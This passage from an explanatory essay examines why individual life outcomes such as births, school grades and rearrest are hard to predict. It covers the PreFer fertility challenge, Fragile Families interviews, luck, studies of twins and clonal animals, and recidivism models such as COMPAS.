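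The long data were the Dutch registers, which covered 5.9 million people in the target age group, with about 4 million in the training data and over a million in the holdout data. They included incomes, jobs, schooling, housing and family ties, mostly since 1995, and teams could look up whether a person's siblings, colleagues or neighbours had recently had children. The organisers left out medical records because they are sensitive. The wide data came from the LISS panel, a long-running survey with more than 30,000 variables on subjects from religion to relationship quality. The outcome was known for only 1,382 people in this dataset, 987 in the training data and 395 in the holdout data.

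Forty-one teams submitted 69 models for the survey, and twelve teams submitted 11 models for the registers. The table compares the models' results, which Sivak and colleagues report, with those of simple benchmarks.

| Data and model | F1 | Precision | Recall | R² | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, basic demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Registers, best entry | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
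| Survey, basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Survey, stated intentions only | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Survey, best entry | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The same team won both parts with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On the register data, the winning F1 score is three times that of the demographic benchmark, but this overstates the improvement because the benchmark predicted a birth only if its probability exceeded 50%, while the winners chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 score. R² and AUC, which do not depend on a cut-off, show a smaller but still substantial gain.

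An R² of 0.53 is far above the best score of 0.23 in the Fragile Families Challenge, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. PreFer covered three years instead of six, and some of the children had already been conceived when the data ended. The best register model predicted births in early 2021 much more reliably than later ones, and its success rate fell most steeply over the first few months.

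### Why the survey did better

Predictions from the survey, which had fewer than a thousand respondents, had a higher F1 score (0.76) than predictions from the registers, which covered 4 million people (0.59). The two scores are not directly comparable, however, because births were more common in the survey data (22% of people) than in the registers (15%). The percentages differed because of missing answers. The organisers could record a "yes" for someone who reported a birth in 2021 and then left the panel, but they had to drop anyone who reported no birth and then left, because they could not know the outcome.

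Sivak and colleagues corrected for this in two steps. They first used the registers to look up the missing outcomes of people in the survey's training data, which lowered the birth rate in that data to 15% and increased the number of usable cases to 1,688. The retrained model scored 0.68. They then randomly removed some of the parents from the holdout data to bring its birth rate to 15% as well, and the score fell to 0.63. Most of the survey's apparent lead disappeared. The remaining lead is uncertain because the holdout data included only 395 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.69.

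The researchers could link the two sources, so they also compared both models on the same people. On the survey's holdout data, the mean squared error was 0.12 for the register model and 0.09 for the survey model. This is better evidence that the survey did at least as well, though the register model was at some disadvantage because it had learned from the whole population, while the survey model had learned from the kind of people who stay in a survey panel.

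The survey, unlike the registers, recorded people's own plans. It asked respondents whether they expected to have more children and, if so, within how many years. A model using only the answers to these two questions had an F1 score of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed all the questions about intentions from the winning model, its score dropped from 0.76 to 0.65, so dozens of facts about a person's work, home and relationships predicted about as well as the two answers alone.

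Some of this predictive power comes from the fact that respondents could answer that they or their partner were already pregnant. But a couple's decision to try for a child next year may also depend on conversations, finances and feelings that registers don't record separately. A single answer sums these up, so one well-chosen question can improve predictions more than millions of additional cases.

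### Why millions of cases added so little

Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes. When trained on about as many people as the survey had, it reached an F1 score of 0.50. The score rose with sample size, but only marginally after about 100,000 people, and it reached only 0.59 with the full 4 million. The survey model's score started to level off at about 1,000 people, although it could be measured only up to 1,688.

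This largely rules out small samples as an explanation for poor predictions, at least for this model and outcome. The training data covered about two thousand times as many people as in the Fragile Families Challenge, yet all five of the best models still missed one in five of the people who had a child.

However, the curve describes a single model, which used about 100 hand-picked variables. A more flexible model with more variables might have kept improving. In another of the study's experiments, the researchers added the register model's predictions to the survey model as an extra variable. This did not help when the register model had learned from 500,000 people and used only variables that the survey also had. With 4 million people, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.65, and with all the register variables it reached 0.68. These differences are small for a test on 395 people, but they suggest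 that very large samples still improved the predictions.

### A ceiling from human biology

The flat learning curve shows that this model had little more to gain from extra cases, but not how much better a predictor with better information could do. For most life outcomes there is no good way to find out. Births are an exception, because medical researchers have measured some of the chances involved. Even for a healthy couple who are trying for a child, conception in any given month is uncertain, some pregnancies end in a loss, and contraception sometimes fails. Sivak and colleagues used these measurements to simulate a population in which only chance of this kind could cause errors:

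1. They drew people at random from 1,231 women in the survey, keeping each woman's age, her intentions and whether she had a partner.
2. They gave each simulated person a monthly chance of conceiving and an age at which she would become infertile, drawn at random from published distributions.
3. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried to conceive every month. The simulation decided by chance when she conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a live birth.
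4. Everyone else had no children, except for a few women with partners, chosen at random, whose contraception failed.
5. The researchers trained a simple model on age, partnership and intentions, and tested it on other simulated people.

Since nothing else except chance affected births in the simulation, a model given those three facts had all the information that could help predict them. Any errors it made were due to chance, so its score is an estimate of the best score any model could achieve.

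The result depends heavily on contraceptive failure. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of those follow from using no contraception, or using it badly, which a model might partly predict. Sivak and colleagues therefore tried a range of values:

| Share of births due to contraceptive failure | Ceiling on F1, survey | Ceiling on F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 17% | 0.86 | 0.88 |

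If 17 of every 100 births are to women who cannot be distinguished from others who do not want a child, no model can identify more than about 83% of births. In the simulation, precision was 0.91, because some couples who try for a child do not have one in time. The harmonic mean of 0.91 and 0.83 is about 0.87, which explains the lower figure.

The best survey model also had a precision of 0.91. When it predicted a birth, it was right about as often as the simulated ceiling allows. It fell short only in recall, finding 66% of the births, while the ceiling is between 83% and 98%. It missed births to people who did not look like future parents in 2020. Over all the rounds of the survey contest, the teams raised recall by only 8 percentage points.

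Chance in reproduction therefore accounts for some of the error, but probably not most of it. The best survey model fell 0.24 short of a perfect F1 score, and the simulated chances account for 0.06 to 0.14 of that 0.24. The register model fell 0.41 short, and they account for 0.04 to 0.12 of that 0.41.

Better models could close only part of the remaining gap. The simulated women never changed their minds, separated from their partners or met new ones. Real people do all of these things, often for reasons nobody could have known in 2020, so the true ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one. However, medical or genetic data might predict some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as chance. Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is more likely to be too high than too low, which seems right given how much of ordinary life the simulation leaves out.

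The simulated maximum F1 score of 0.88 to 0.96 assumes that the predictor has data on the intentions of all 5.9 million people, but the registers do not record intentions. The maximum for the register data alone is presumably lower, though the simulation cannot show by how much. The winning score of 0.59 could be close to that maximum.

Sivak and Stulp (2026) suggest in a conference abstract, *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, that the modest accuracy "may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". The simulation supports this only in part. It shows that some of the error would remain for any realistic predictor, but the rest, which is larger, could come from missing information, weak methods or chance events outside reproduction, and the study cannot separate these causes.

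### Life stories for language models

Two of the register teams used methods much like those behind chatbots. One trained a transformer, modeled on life2vec, on about 19 million life sequences, which included events in the lives of parents and partners. It scored 0.57, just below the winner's 0.59.

The other team used an approach called the Book of Life, which converts a person's records into a short biography in ordinary language. Researchers hope that a language model has learned a good deal about families, jobs and housing from the internet and can apply it to the biography. Ordinary prediction methods need a table with the same columns for everybody, which can lose much of the order and context of events. Matthew Salganik, who organised the Fragile Families Challenge and helped to develop the Book of Life, took inspiration from the ImageNet contest, according to Princeton University's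 *The Book of Life*. A new kind of neural network beat the established methods for recognising images in that contest in 2012 and set off the current boom in AI.

This did not happen in PreFer. The Book of Life entry also scored 0.57, but this is little evidence about language models. To fit more information into the text, the team had added a sentence giving the probability of a birth predicted by a separate model, made of boosted decision trees. The team attributes the score mainly to that sentence, and a version without it did worse in their own tests. A joint entry included the winning team's predictions in the biographies instead. It scored 0.50, while those predictions had scored 0.59 on their own, so the language model made them worse.

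However, the experiment was a weak test of the idea. The team used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model even in 2024. Limits on memory and computing time kept each biography to about three pages, covering basic facts, the current household and the last ten homes. The biographies therefore left out most of the detail that was supposed to give the method its advantage. Language models did not beat decision trees under those conditions, but the experiment does not show what a much stronger model could do with a full-length biography.

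A later project, *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), had more success with a different task. The researchers trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. They cut off each history at a random point and had the model predict the next recorded event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis, and the person's age when it happened.

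| Model | Right event | Right event and right age | Average error in age when the event is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| Boosted decision trees | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 50.4% | 8.8% | 2.81 years |

LifeSentence was only slightly better than the decision trees at predicting which event would come next, but much better at predicting when. When it predicted the event correctly, it also got the age right in 57% of cases, compared with 26% for the trees. The transformer that Liu and colleagues trained from scratch was the worst at predicting the type of event, which supports their argument that a model with prior knowledge from ordinary text needs data on far fewer lives.

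These percentages are much higher than one might expect after PreFer, but the task is easier in an important way, because the model only has to choose which of 20 types of event comes next. Some answers are almost automatic. For example, people who begin military service nearly always end it. The task in PreFer was to predict whether a particular event would happen within a fixed period, and for most people it did not. When Liu and colleagues used LifeSentence to predict when a particular future event would happen, its average error was 4.2 years.

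The model also generated whole futures, covering 23 years on average. Of all the types of event that occurred in either the predicted or the actual future, about 63% occurred in both. Taken together, the generated lives reproduced well-known patterns, such as the fall in women's earnings after they have children. As with the lifespans of college graduates, though, accurate averages do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

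LifeSentence and life2vec both beat the other models they were tested against, and the best PreFer entries comfortably beat the demographic benchmarks. None of these results exceeds an estimated ceiling on predictive performance, since only PreFer came with such an estimate and its best scores are well below it.

### People's own consistency as a ceiling

Survey answers offer a more direct way to look for a ceiling on prediction. Besides death, Savcisens and colleagues used life2vec to predict how people would respond to four statements, such as "On most days, I feel cheerful and optimistic". It did better than guessing and better than the recurrent network on all four, though its lead over the network was statistically significant for only two. No model could have scored perfectly, because people do not always give the same answer twice.

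Some researchers use language models to imitate individual survey respondents and compare the models' accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers in a second interview. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a model predicts 68% of all answers correctly, its accuracy is 85% of human consistency. This is fairer than expecting perfect accuracy, but human consistency is not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy.

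Suppose a woman answers a yes-or-no question partly according to her mood, and says "yes" nine times out of ten. The chance that two of her answers agree is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A model that always predicts "yes" for her will be right 90% of the time. It predicts her answers better than her own previous answer does, because that answer also depended partly on her mood. A model's accuracy can therefore reach 110% of her consistency.

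The true ceiling in this example is 90%, but finding it would require asking her the same question many times. She would start to remember her earlier answers, which would make her seem more consistent than she is. If the interviews were months apart, she might change her mind between them, and the measured consistency would then be too low a ceiling for predicting what she would have said on the first day.

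## Why do predictions of individual lives go wrong?

Accuracy scores measure how far predictions miss, but they don't show what happened to the people. Lundberg and colleagues tried to find out by interviewing 40 families from the Fragile Families Challenge. Charles's family was one of them, and the winning model's predictions for several children in the other families were as far off as its prediction for him.

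### Interviews with 40 families

The researchers used the model's errors to decide which families to visit. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, an earlier working paper by Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), describes the procedure. They considered only holdout families in three cities. In each city, they sorted the children into three equal groups by predicted grades. From each group they took the child who had most exceeded the prediction, the child who had fallen furthest short of it, and three others picked at random from across the remaining range of errors. This gave 45 families, 18 of them extreme cases. Seven of the 45 families did not take part, and the team found replacements for two.

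Two researchers attended each interview. The lead interviewer didn't know the child's grades at fifteen or the size of the model's error, so they could not steer the conversation towards an explanation. The second researcher knew both and could ask further questions at the end. The researchers interviewed 39 of the young people and 34 of their caregivers.

Bella's parents had both finished high school, had married soon after her birth and had steady jobs. In *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, Salganik and Edin (2024) report that her predicted grade average was 3.06 and her actual one was 1.50. After the last survey the model could use, at age nine, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed, which left Bella more or less without parents. As with Charles's term in the basement, that survey could not have recorded these events.

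Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 rather than 3.04. When she was small, her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. The survey didn't include questions about these helpers, although it could have.

In Hennessey's case, the survey did ask the right question. At nine, she chose the lowest of four answers to describe her closeness to her mother, "not very close". As a young adult, she told interviewers about physical fights, calls to the police and nights when her mother put her out of the house. The model had to treat her like every other child who gave that survey answer, and it predicted 2.71, whereas she reported 1.25. Because she gave the interviewers these details in hindsight, however, it is not certain how bad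 things already were when she was nine.

Other young people mentioned help that no survey designer would think to ask about. A wealthy family from another state had mentored one boy, and another boy's landlord had built him a gym in the basement. Even if a survey asked about such help, very few children would have received it. Suppose that one child in 500 has a landlord like that. The 1,165 training families with usable grades would then include about two such children. With a typical error of 0.6 grade points per child, the estimated effect of the landlord would be uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, which is too imprecise to be useful. With 100,000 children there would be 200 cases, and the uncertainty would fall to about 0.04. Estimating the effects of combinations of facts is harder still. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000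 and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate.

| Source of error | Example | Would more children help? | Would better questions at age nine help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the data end | Bella's father dies | No | No |
| Facts never measured | Lola's neighbour and grandparents | No | Yes |
| Facts measured badly | Hennessey's relationship with her mother | No | Yes |
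| Patterns too rare to learn | A landlord who builds a gym | Yes | No, and more questions may make it worse |

The interviews are better evidence that these sources exist than of how much each one matters. The lead interviewer did not know how the grades had turned out, but the families did, and people who look back on a bad year can usually find a reason for it. Many children lose a parent and keep up their grades. Judging how much such events explain would require knowing how often they also happened to the children whose grades the model predicted well. The researchers interviewed some of those children but do not report how many had experienced such events.

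The team found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. This did not surprise them, since experts from several fields had already helped choose the survey's thousands of questions. The unmeasured facts they did find, such as the help Lola received, seemed important only in specific cases. With only 40 families, this is not conclusive, but it gives little reason to hope that adding one or two well-chosen questions would help as much as the questions about intentions did in predicting births in the Netherlands.

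### Luck as a name for what is left over

Sociologists have recently begun to study luck seriously. *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (2026), a review by Arnout van de Rijt, Fabrizio Bernardi, William Folley and Lucas Sage, connects three kinds of work: theories that luck plays a large part in people's success, studies that find lives hard to predict, and studies that estimate the effects of random events. The review treats unexpected events as a likely cause of the poor predictions.

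An event can be unexpected without being random, though. It is unexpected if nothing in the available data pointed to it, and random if it was equally likely to happen to all kinds of people. Layoffs are often unexpected but seldom random, since some workers are far more likely than others to be laid off. Even the death of a parent is more common in some groups than in others.

Prediction studies can detect that an outcome was unexpected, but not whether luck caused it. *Unequal Luck* uses two American datasets and compares siblings. It defines luck as chance events that add to or reduce the resources a student needs for education, and uses unexplained variance as an indirect measure of it. By that measure, luck matters most for students from poor families who are otherwise well suited to education. But unexplained variance also comes from Lola's neighbour, Hennessey's four-answer question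 and anything the model failed to learn. If surveys describe such students less well than others, their lives will seem more subject to luck than they are.

Interviewers can run into the same problem. A study described on Wonkhe, a higher-education website, followed 20 working-class young people for 11 years. The researchers had not planned to study luck, but took it up when they found turning points that their theory could not easily explain, such as a chance meeting at fifteen that gave one young man a mentor.

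Some studies start with a random event and trace its effects, instead of starting with prediction errors. *Getting Lucky* (2022) measures luck in the final exams of Norwegian high-school students and finds that it was unrelated to their earlier characteristics. Differences between lucky and unlucky students are therefore probably due to luck, which had a substantial effect on their results at school.

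With such estimates, we can also check whether the known events are large and common enough to account for the errors. Suppose that a misfortune happens to 3% of children between nine and fifteen and lowers their grades by half a point on average. It adds 0.03 × 0.97 × 0.5², or about 0.007, to the variance in grades. The total variance in the Challenge was about 0.42, so this misfortune explains less than 2% of it. It would take nearly fifty unrelated kinds of event, each as common and as harmful, to account for the 81% that the best model left unexplained. A handful of dramatic events therefore can't explain all of the errors, and the rest must come from many smaller events or from the other sources in the table.

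Averages can hide part of the effect, however. In *Disparate Effects of Disruptive Events on Children*, Torche, Fletcher and Brand stress that the same event can harm some groups of children far more than others. If half of the affected children lose a full point and the others lose nothing, the misfortune adds about twice as much variance as it would if each lost half a point. A predictor who knew which children were affected, but not which were vulnerable, could remove only about half of that variance.

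Small events can also matter more if their effects grow. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) show in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* that lasting differences can arise among identical people if each outcome makes similar outcomes more likely later. The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Over many draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

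Before the first draw, complete knowledge of the urn gives an R² of zero for the final share. After n draws, the best possible R² is n ÷ (n + 2), which is 0.5 after two draws, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred. If careers work at all like this, they will be nearly unpredictable at the start and highly predictable later, much as household income was in the Challenge families. *Luck and Success in Millions of Life Courses* (van de Rijt, 2025) describes a direct test of whether careers do work this way, using data on thousands of Americans and millions of Swedes. The test pairs people who had led similar lives until one of them had a stroke of luck, then checks whether the gap between their incomes grows.

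### Identical twins

Identical twins who grow up together have the same genes, the same parents and usually the same school, yet they turn out differently. In 1987 the psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels considered the possibility that such differences come from accidents peculiar to each child, too unsystematic to study. They called this a "gloomy prospect" and hoped the causes would prove systematic. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer argued in 2000 that they had dismissed this possibility too quickly.

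Identical twins offer a rough way to estimate a predictability ceiling, because each pair is roughly the same case observed twice. If an outcome has a correlation of 0.6 between identical twins, a predictor who knew everything the twins share, including every gene, could reach an R² of at most 0.6. Such a predictor would know much more than any of the 160 teams in the Challenge, which had no genetic data. The other 40% of the variance would come from whatever the twins do not share and from errors in measuring the outcome.

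The prospects for prediction are better for some outcomes than for others. Nielsen and Roos (2010) estimate that the environment twins share accounts for 41% of the variance in Americans' educational attainment, compared with 30% for other siblings. Genes and everything specific to each twin account for the remaining 59%. Nielsen and Roos consider the shared environment's contribution larger than is typical for cognitive outcomes such as IQ, and interpret it as a sign of unequal opportunity.

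Twins make a poor experiment because researchers can't control what happens to them. One twin may be heavier at birth, sit next to a different child at school or catch a worse case of measles. Researchers can control the conditions of laboratory animals much more tightly.

### Mice and fish raised alike

In one experiment, researchers kept forty genetically identical mice in a single large, varied enclosure for several months. According to the review *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability*, the mice came to differ significantly in how widely they explored. Another review, *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, reports that these differences explained 20% of the variance in the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory.

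Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, kept 40 such mice in a varied enclosure for three months and 40 in standard cages. The varied enclosure made the mice differ more from one another, but only in some traits. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* tracked 38 mice for 12 weeks and found that the differences in roaming grew over time.

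These mice lived in groups, so they could have different experiences in the same enclosure. A mouse that meets an aggressive neighbour on its first night, for example, may explore less from then on. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) avoided this problem in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* by using the Amazon molly, a small fish whose young are clones of their mother and need no parental care. They moved some fish into individual compartments directly after birth and others after 7 or 28 days in groups of four. At seven weeks, they tested 94 fish four times each, recording how far each one swam in five minutes.

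Stable differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in swimming, even among cloned fish that had been alone since birth. The other 70% or so was mostly variation in the same fish from one test to the next. Early contact with other fish made no detectable difference. Despite the tight control, the clones varied about as much as ordinary fish of a related species.

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, then looked for when the differences begin. They put 26 newborn clones into identical tanks and photographed each one every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks. On the first day, stable differences between the fish already accounted for 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed, with a plausible range of 48% to 80%. Neither the fish's mother nor its body size explained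 these differences. The gaps between fast and slow swimmers then widened gradually, as one would expect if behaviour reinforces itself.

### Small causes and no causes

Bierbach and colleagues suggested that individuality might be an inherently unpredictable result of development. A later experiment by some of the same researchers gives a reason to doubt this. A fish's swimming speed on its first day was strongly related to its speed in its tenth week. Someone who knew only the genes and the tank would have had to make the same prediction for every fish. Observing the first day as well would have allowed much better predictions, so part of the variation that had seemed to be chance was predictable from something nobody had measured.

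Similarly, *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* found that genetically identical mouse pups differed according to how their mothers had cared for them. This is a correlation, but it shows that describing the pups as "same genes, same cage" left out an observable difference in their care.

When nearly identical individuals diverge, it shows that the outcome is sensitive to small differences, not that it has no causes. The fish could have differed in the hormones or nutrients they received before birth, in the chemical marks that switch genes on or off, or in the random movements of molecules as their brains formed. Laskowski and colleagues add that something may have happened in the few hours before each fish reached its tank. Of these possible causes, only the random movement of molecules is close to what people usually mean by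 chance.

A defender of the gloomy prospect can accept all this and reply that, in practice, a cause nobody can measure limits a forecaster as much as pure chance would. The researchers controlled genes, light, temperature and food, took nearly a million photographs of each fish, and still could not identify what made the newborns differ. For a human child, the equivalent information might include the state of individual cells before birth, and collecting it could well disturb the development it was meant to predict. If small differences also grow, as they do in chaotic systems, the measurements would have to be extraordinarily precise.

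This reply is convincing for predictions made at the start of a life, but it becomes weaker as the life goes on. A difference between the fish that was too small to detect before birth was clear from a day's swimming. Over the ten weeks, the fish's current behaviour also became a better predictor of their behaviour several weeks later. Large outside events can also be taken into account once they happen. Nobody could have learned of the death of Bella's father from a survey of nine-year-olds, but her school could have known about it within days. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect very short-range predictions to be an exception to the generally low accuracy. However, a prediction made after the father's death leaves less time to help Bella than an earlier one would.

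## Why do simple models often do as well as complex ones?

Simple models have been hard to beat in most of the studies so far. A single variable did almost as well as a search through thousands of models on the 484 outcomes from the American survey, and decision trees predicted Dutch births as well as transformers did. Researchers have argued most about such results in criminal justice, where American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is hard to justify using a company's secret formula if two facts about a defendant predict reoffending just as well.

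### Lay people, court software and two facts

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial program that had by then assessed more than a million offenders. They paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of 50 defendants each, drawn from a set of 1,000 in Broward County, Florida. The descriptions gave each defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and the participants guessed whether the person would be in trouble with the police again within two years. *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), a summary by Dartmouth, the researchers' university, gives the scores for COMPAS and for the pooled guesses. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) adds the score of a model that Dressel and Farid built.

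| Who or what made the prediction | Information used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One lay person, on average | Short description | 62% |
| Majority vote of 20 lay people | Short description | 67% |
| COMPAS | Questionnaire and criminal record | 65% |
| Simple linear model | Age and number of previous convictions | 67% |

About 48% of the defendants were rearrested, so predicting "no" for everybody would have been right about 52% of the time. In another Route Fifty report (2018), Dressel recalled that accuracy stayed at about 65% even with extra data and more complex methods.

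Comparing the two facts with the 137 that COMPAS collects, as many reports did, is misleading. The company behind COMPAS replied that most of the 137 describe a person's needs, such as treatment, and that only six enter the risk score, so COMPAS may itself be a fairly simple model.

Whether people match the models also depends on the measure. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) reanalysed the same data using probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. Bansak treated the share of the 20 people who predicted a new offence as the crowd's probability, which gave a Brier score of 0.240 (lower is better). A logistic regression (a standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) scored about 0.21, and boosted decision trees did very slightly better. The crowd's R² was about 0.04, compared with about 0.16 and 0.17 for the two models. The simple and complex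 models therefore remained close on this better measure, but the crowd did worse than both because its votes were too often nearly unanimous. As Bansak concedes, the comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, since nobody had asked its members for probabilities.

### When people fall behind

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that Dressel and Farid had made predicting recidivism unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained little besides the most useful facts, and participants learned after each guess whether they had been right. Judges get much more information, and may never learn what happened to the people they released.

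To test this, Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. Under the original conditions, they nearly reproduced the original result, with 64% accuracy for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. They then asked about violent crime, for which the police rearrested only 11% of the same defendants. People who received feedback were right 83% of the time. Those who did not were right only 60% of the time, even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were. COMPAS and the regression both scored 89%, the same as predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime.

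The more telling test used a group of people on probation, of whom 9% returned to prison. Some participants saw only each person's age, sex and past arrests, while others also saw ten more risk factors, such as work, drinking and friends. The extra facts did not help participants much, but they made the regression's risk rankings more accurate. With all the facts available, the half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, compared with an expected 50% for a random half. The half that the regression rated riskiest included 80%.

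Algorithms predicted better than people once there was more to take into account, but the algorithm that beat them was an ordinary regression. The experiment is evidence that statistical methods do better than unaided judgement, not that complex methods do better than simple ones.

In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Robyn Dawes's *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) also compared ways of weighting the variables in a formula. In one example, judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. A regression with estimated weights reached 0.57 on new students. Giving every variable the same weight, which requires no estimation,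 reached 0.60.

### A contest among experts

Dressel and Farid may have had too little data or skill to beat a two-variable model. The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the Department of Justice, ran a better test in 2021. Teams received records on more than 18,000 people released on parole in Georgia and had to estimate the probability that each of 7,807 others would be rearrested in the first, second and third year. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) reports the winners' Brier scores alongside those of naive rules. The table converts the scores for men to R², measured against predicting the overall rate for everyone.

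| Forecast for men | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule using only age, race and sex | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fourth-placed small team | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| First-placed large team | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The winners clearly beat demographic averages, so prior arrests, gang membership and the other records did help with prediction. But the best R² in the first year was only 0.12, and a team that came fourth in a lower category scored almost as well.

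*A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) concludes that simpler models did practically as well as complex, finely tuned ones. Of the 25 winning reports, 17 described decision trees, 10 neural networks and 7 some form of regression, with many teams combining several. One winning team, which used boosted trees, also reports in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2025) that many different models performed very similarly.

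Complex models are sometimes more accurate than simple ones. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) reports 73.7% accuracy for boosted trees and 65.6% for logistic regression. Linear discriminant analysis, another simple linear method and almost ninety years old, reached 71.5% on the same data. The gap between the two simple methods was 5.9 percentage points, larger than the 2.2-point gap between the better one and the trees.

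### Why the extra complexity adds so little

One reason is that predictors overlap. A man with many previous arrests is also more likely to be out of work, to have friends with criminal records and to have been in prison before. Each fact predicts rearrest, but after the first few, the rest mostly repeat what the model already has. The effect is easy to calculate in an idealised case. If each of k predictors has a correlation of r with the outcome and of c with every other predictor, the best linear model reaches

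R² = k × r² ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

If each predictor has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and 0.5 with every other predictor, two predictors give an R² of 0.12, ten give 0.16, and adding more of the same kind cannot raise it above 0.18.

Overlap also explains why Dawes's equal weights worked. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.5 and the ideal weights are three to one, an equally weighted sum still has a correlation of 0.96 with the ideal one, so it keeps 92% of the achievable R². Exact weights matter much less than picking sensible variables and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

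Small samples make things worse for complex models, because every weight that a model has to estimate adds learning error. For an ordinary regression with p weights and n training cases, the expected squared error on new cases grows by a factor of roughly 1 + p ÷ (n − p − 1). Applied to the same idealised predictors, this gives:

| Number of predictors | Best possible R² | Expected R² with 10,000 cases | Expected R² with 1,000 cases |
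|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 137 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Modern methods reduce the harm from added complexity by shrinking the weights towards zero, so it is usually smaller in practice than in the last cell. The potential benefit of added complexity is also small.

Errors in the outcome labels can also hide part of a better model's advantage. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but most datasets record who was arrested again. Some offenders never get caught, and the police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. Suppose the arrest record is wrong for 20% of people, at random. A model that correctly predicts the actual behaviour of 80% of people will score 68% against that record, and one that correctly predicts 70% will score 62%. The ten-point lead shrinks to six, and even a perfect predictor of crime would score only 80%.

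Real errors in arrest records are not random. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, point out that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups, so a model can learn whom the police arrest instead of who offends. They study RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It counts people as reoffenders only if they return to prison under a new sentence. Establishing even this takes complicated legal rules, because courts are slow and some people go back to prison for a crime they committed before their first term.

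Populations also change. A model is trained on people released years ago, under different laws and in a different job market, and the fine patterns that only a complex model can pick up may be the first to go out of date. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020) compares models in Florida and Kentucky and recommends training separate ones for each place and updating them over time. RisCanvi often lacks recent data, according to Singh and Castillo. When they assembled a dataset 17 times as large as the one behind the current tool, they got significantly better accuracy from a scoring system with small whole-number weights, which a prison officer could add up by hand. The statistician David Hand argues more generally in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that simple methods capture most of the available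 accuracy, and that population changes and bad labels can easily outweigh the small gain that remains.

With data this noisy, many different models fit about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give plausible but conflicting accounts of one crime. Models that are equally accurate can still make different predictions about the same person. In Dressel and Farid's experiment, the crowd and COMPAS were nearly equally accurate but agreed on only 69% of the defendants, so exactly one of them was right about each of the other 31%. Singh and Castillo found that their own models agreed much more than in the theoretical worst case, and propose using the lowest predicted risk when the models still disagree about a prisoner.

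### What a tie between models proves

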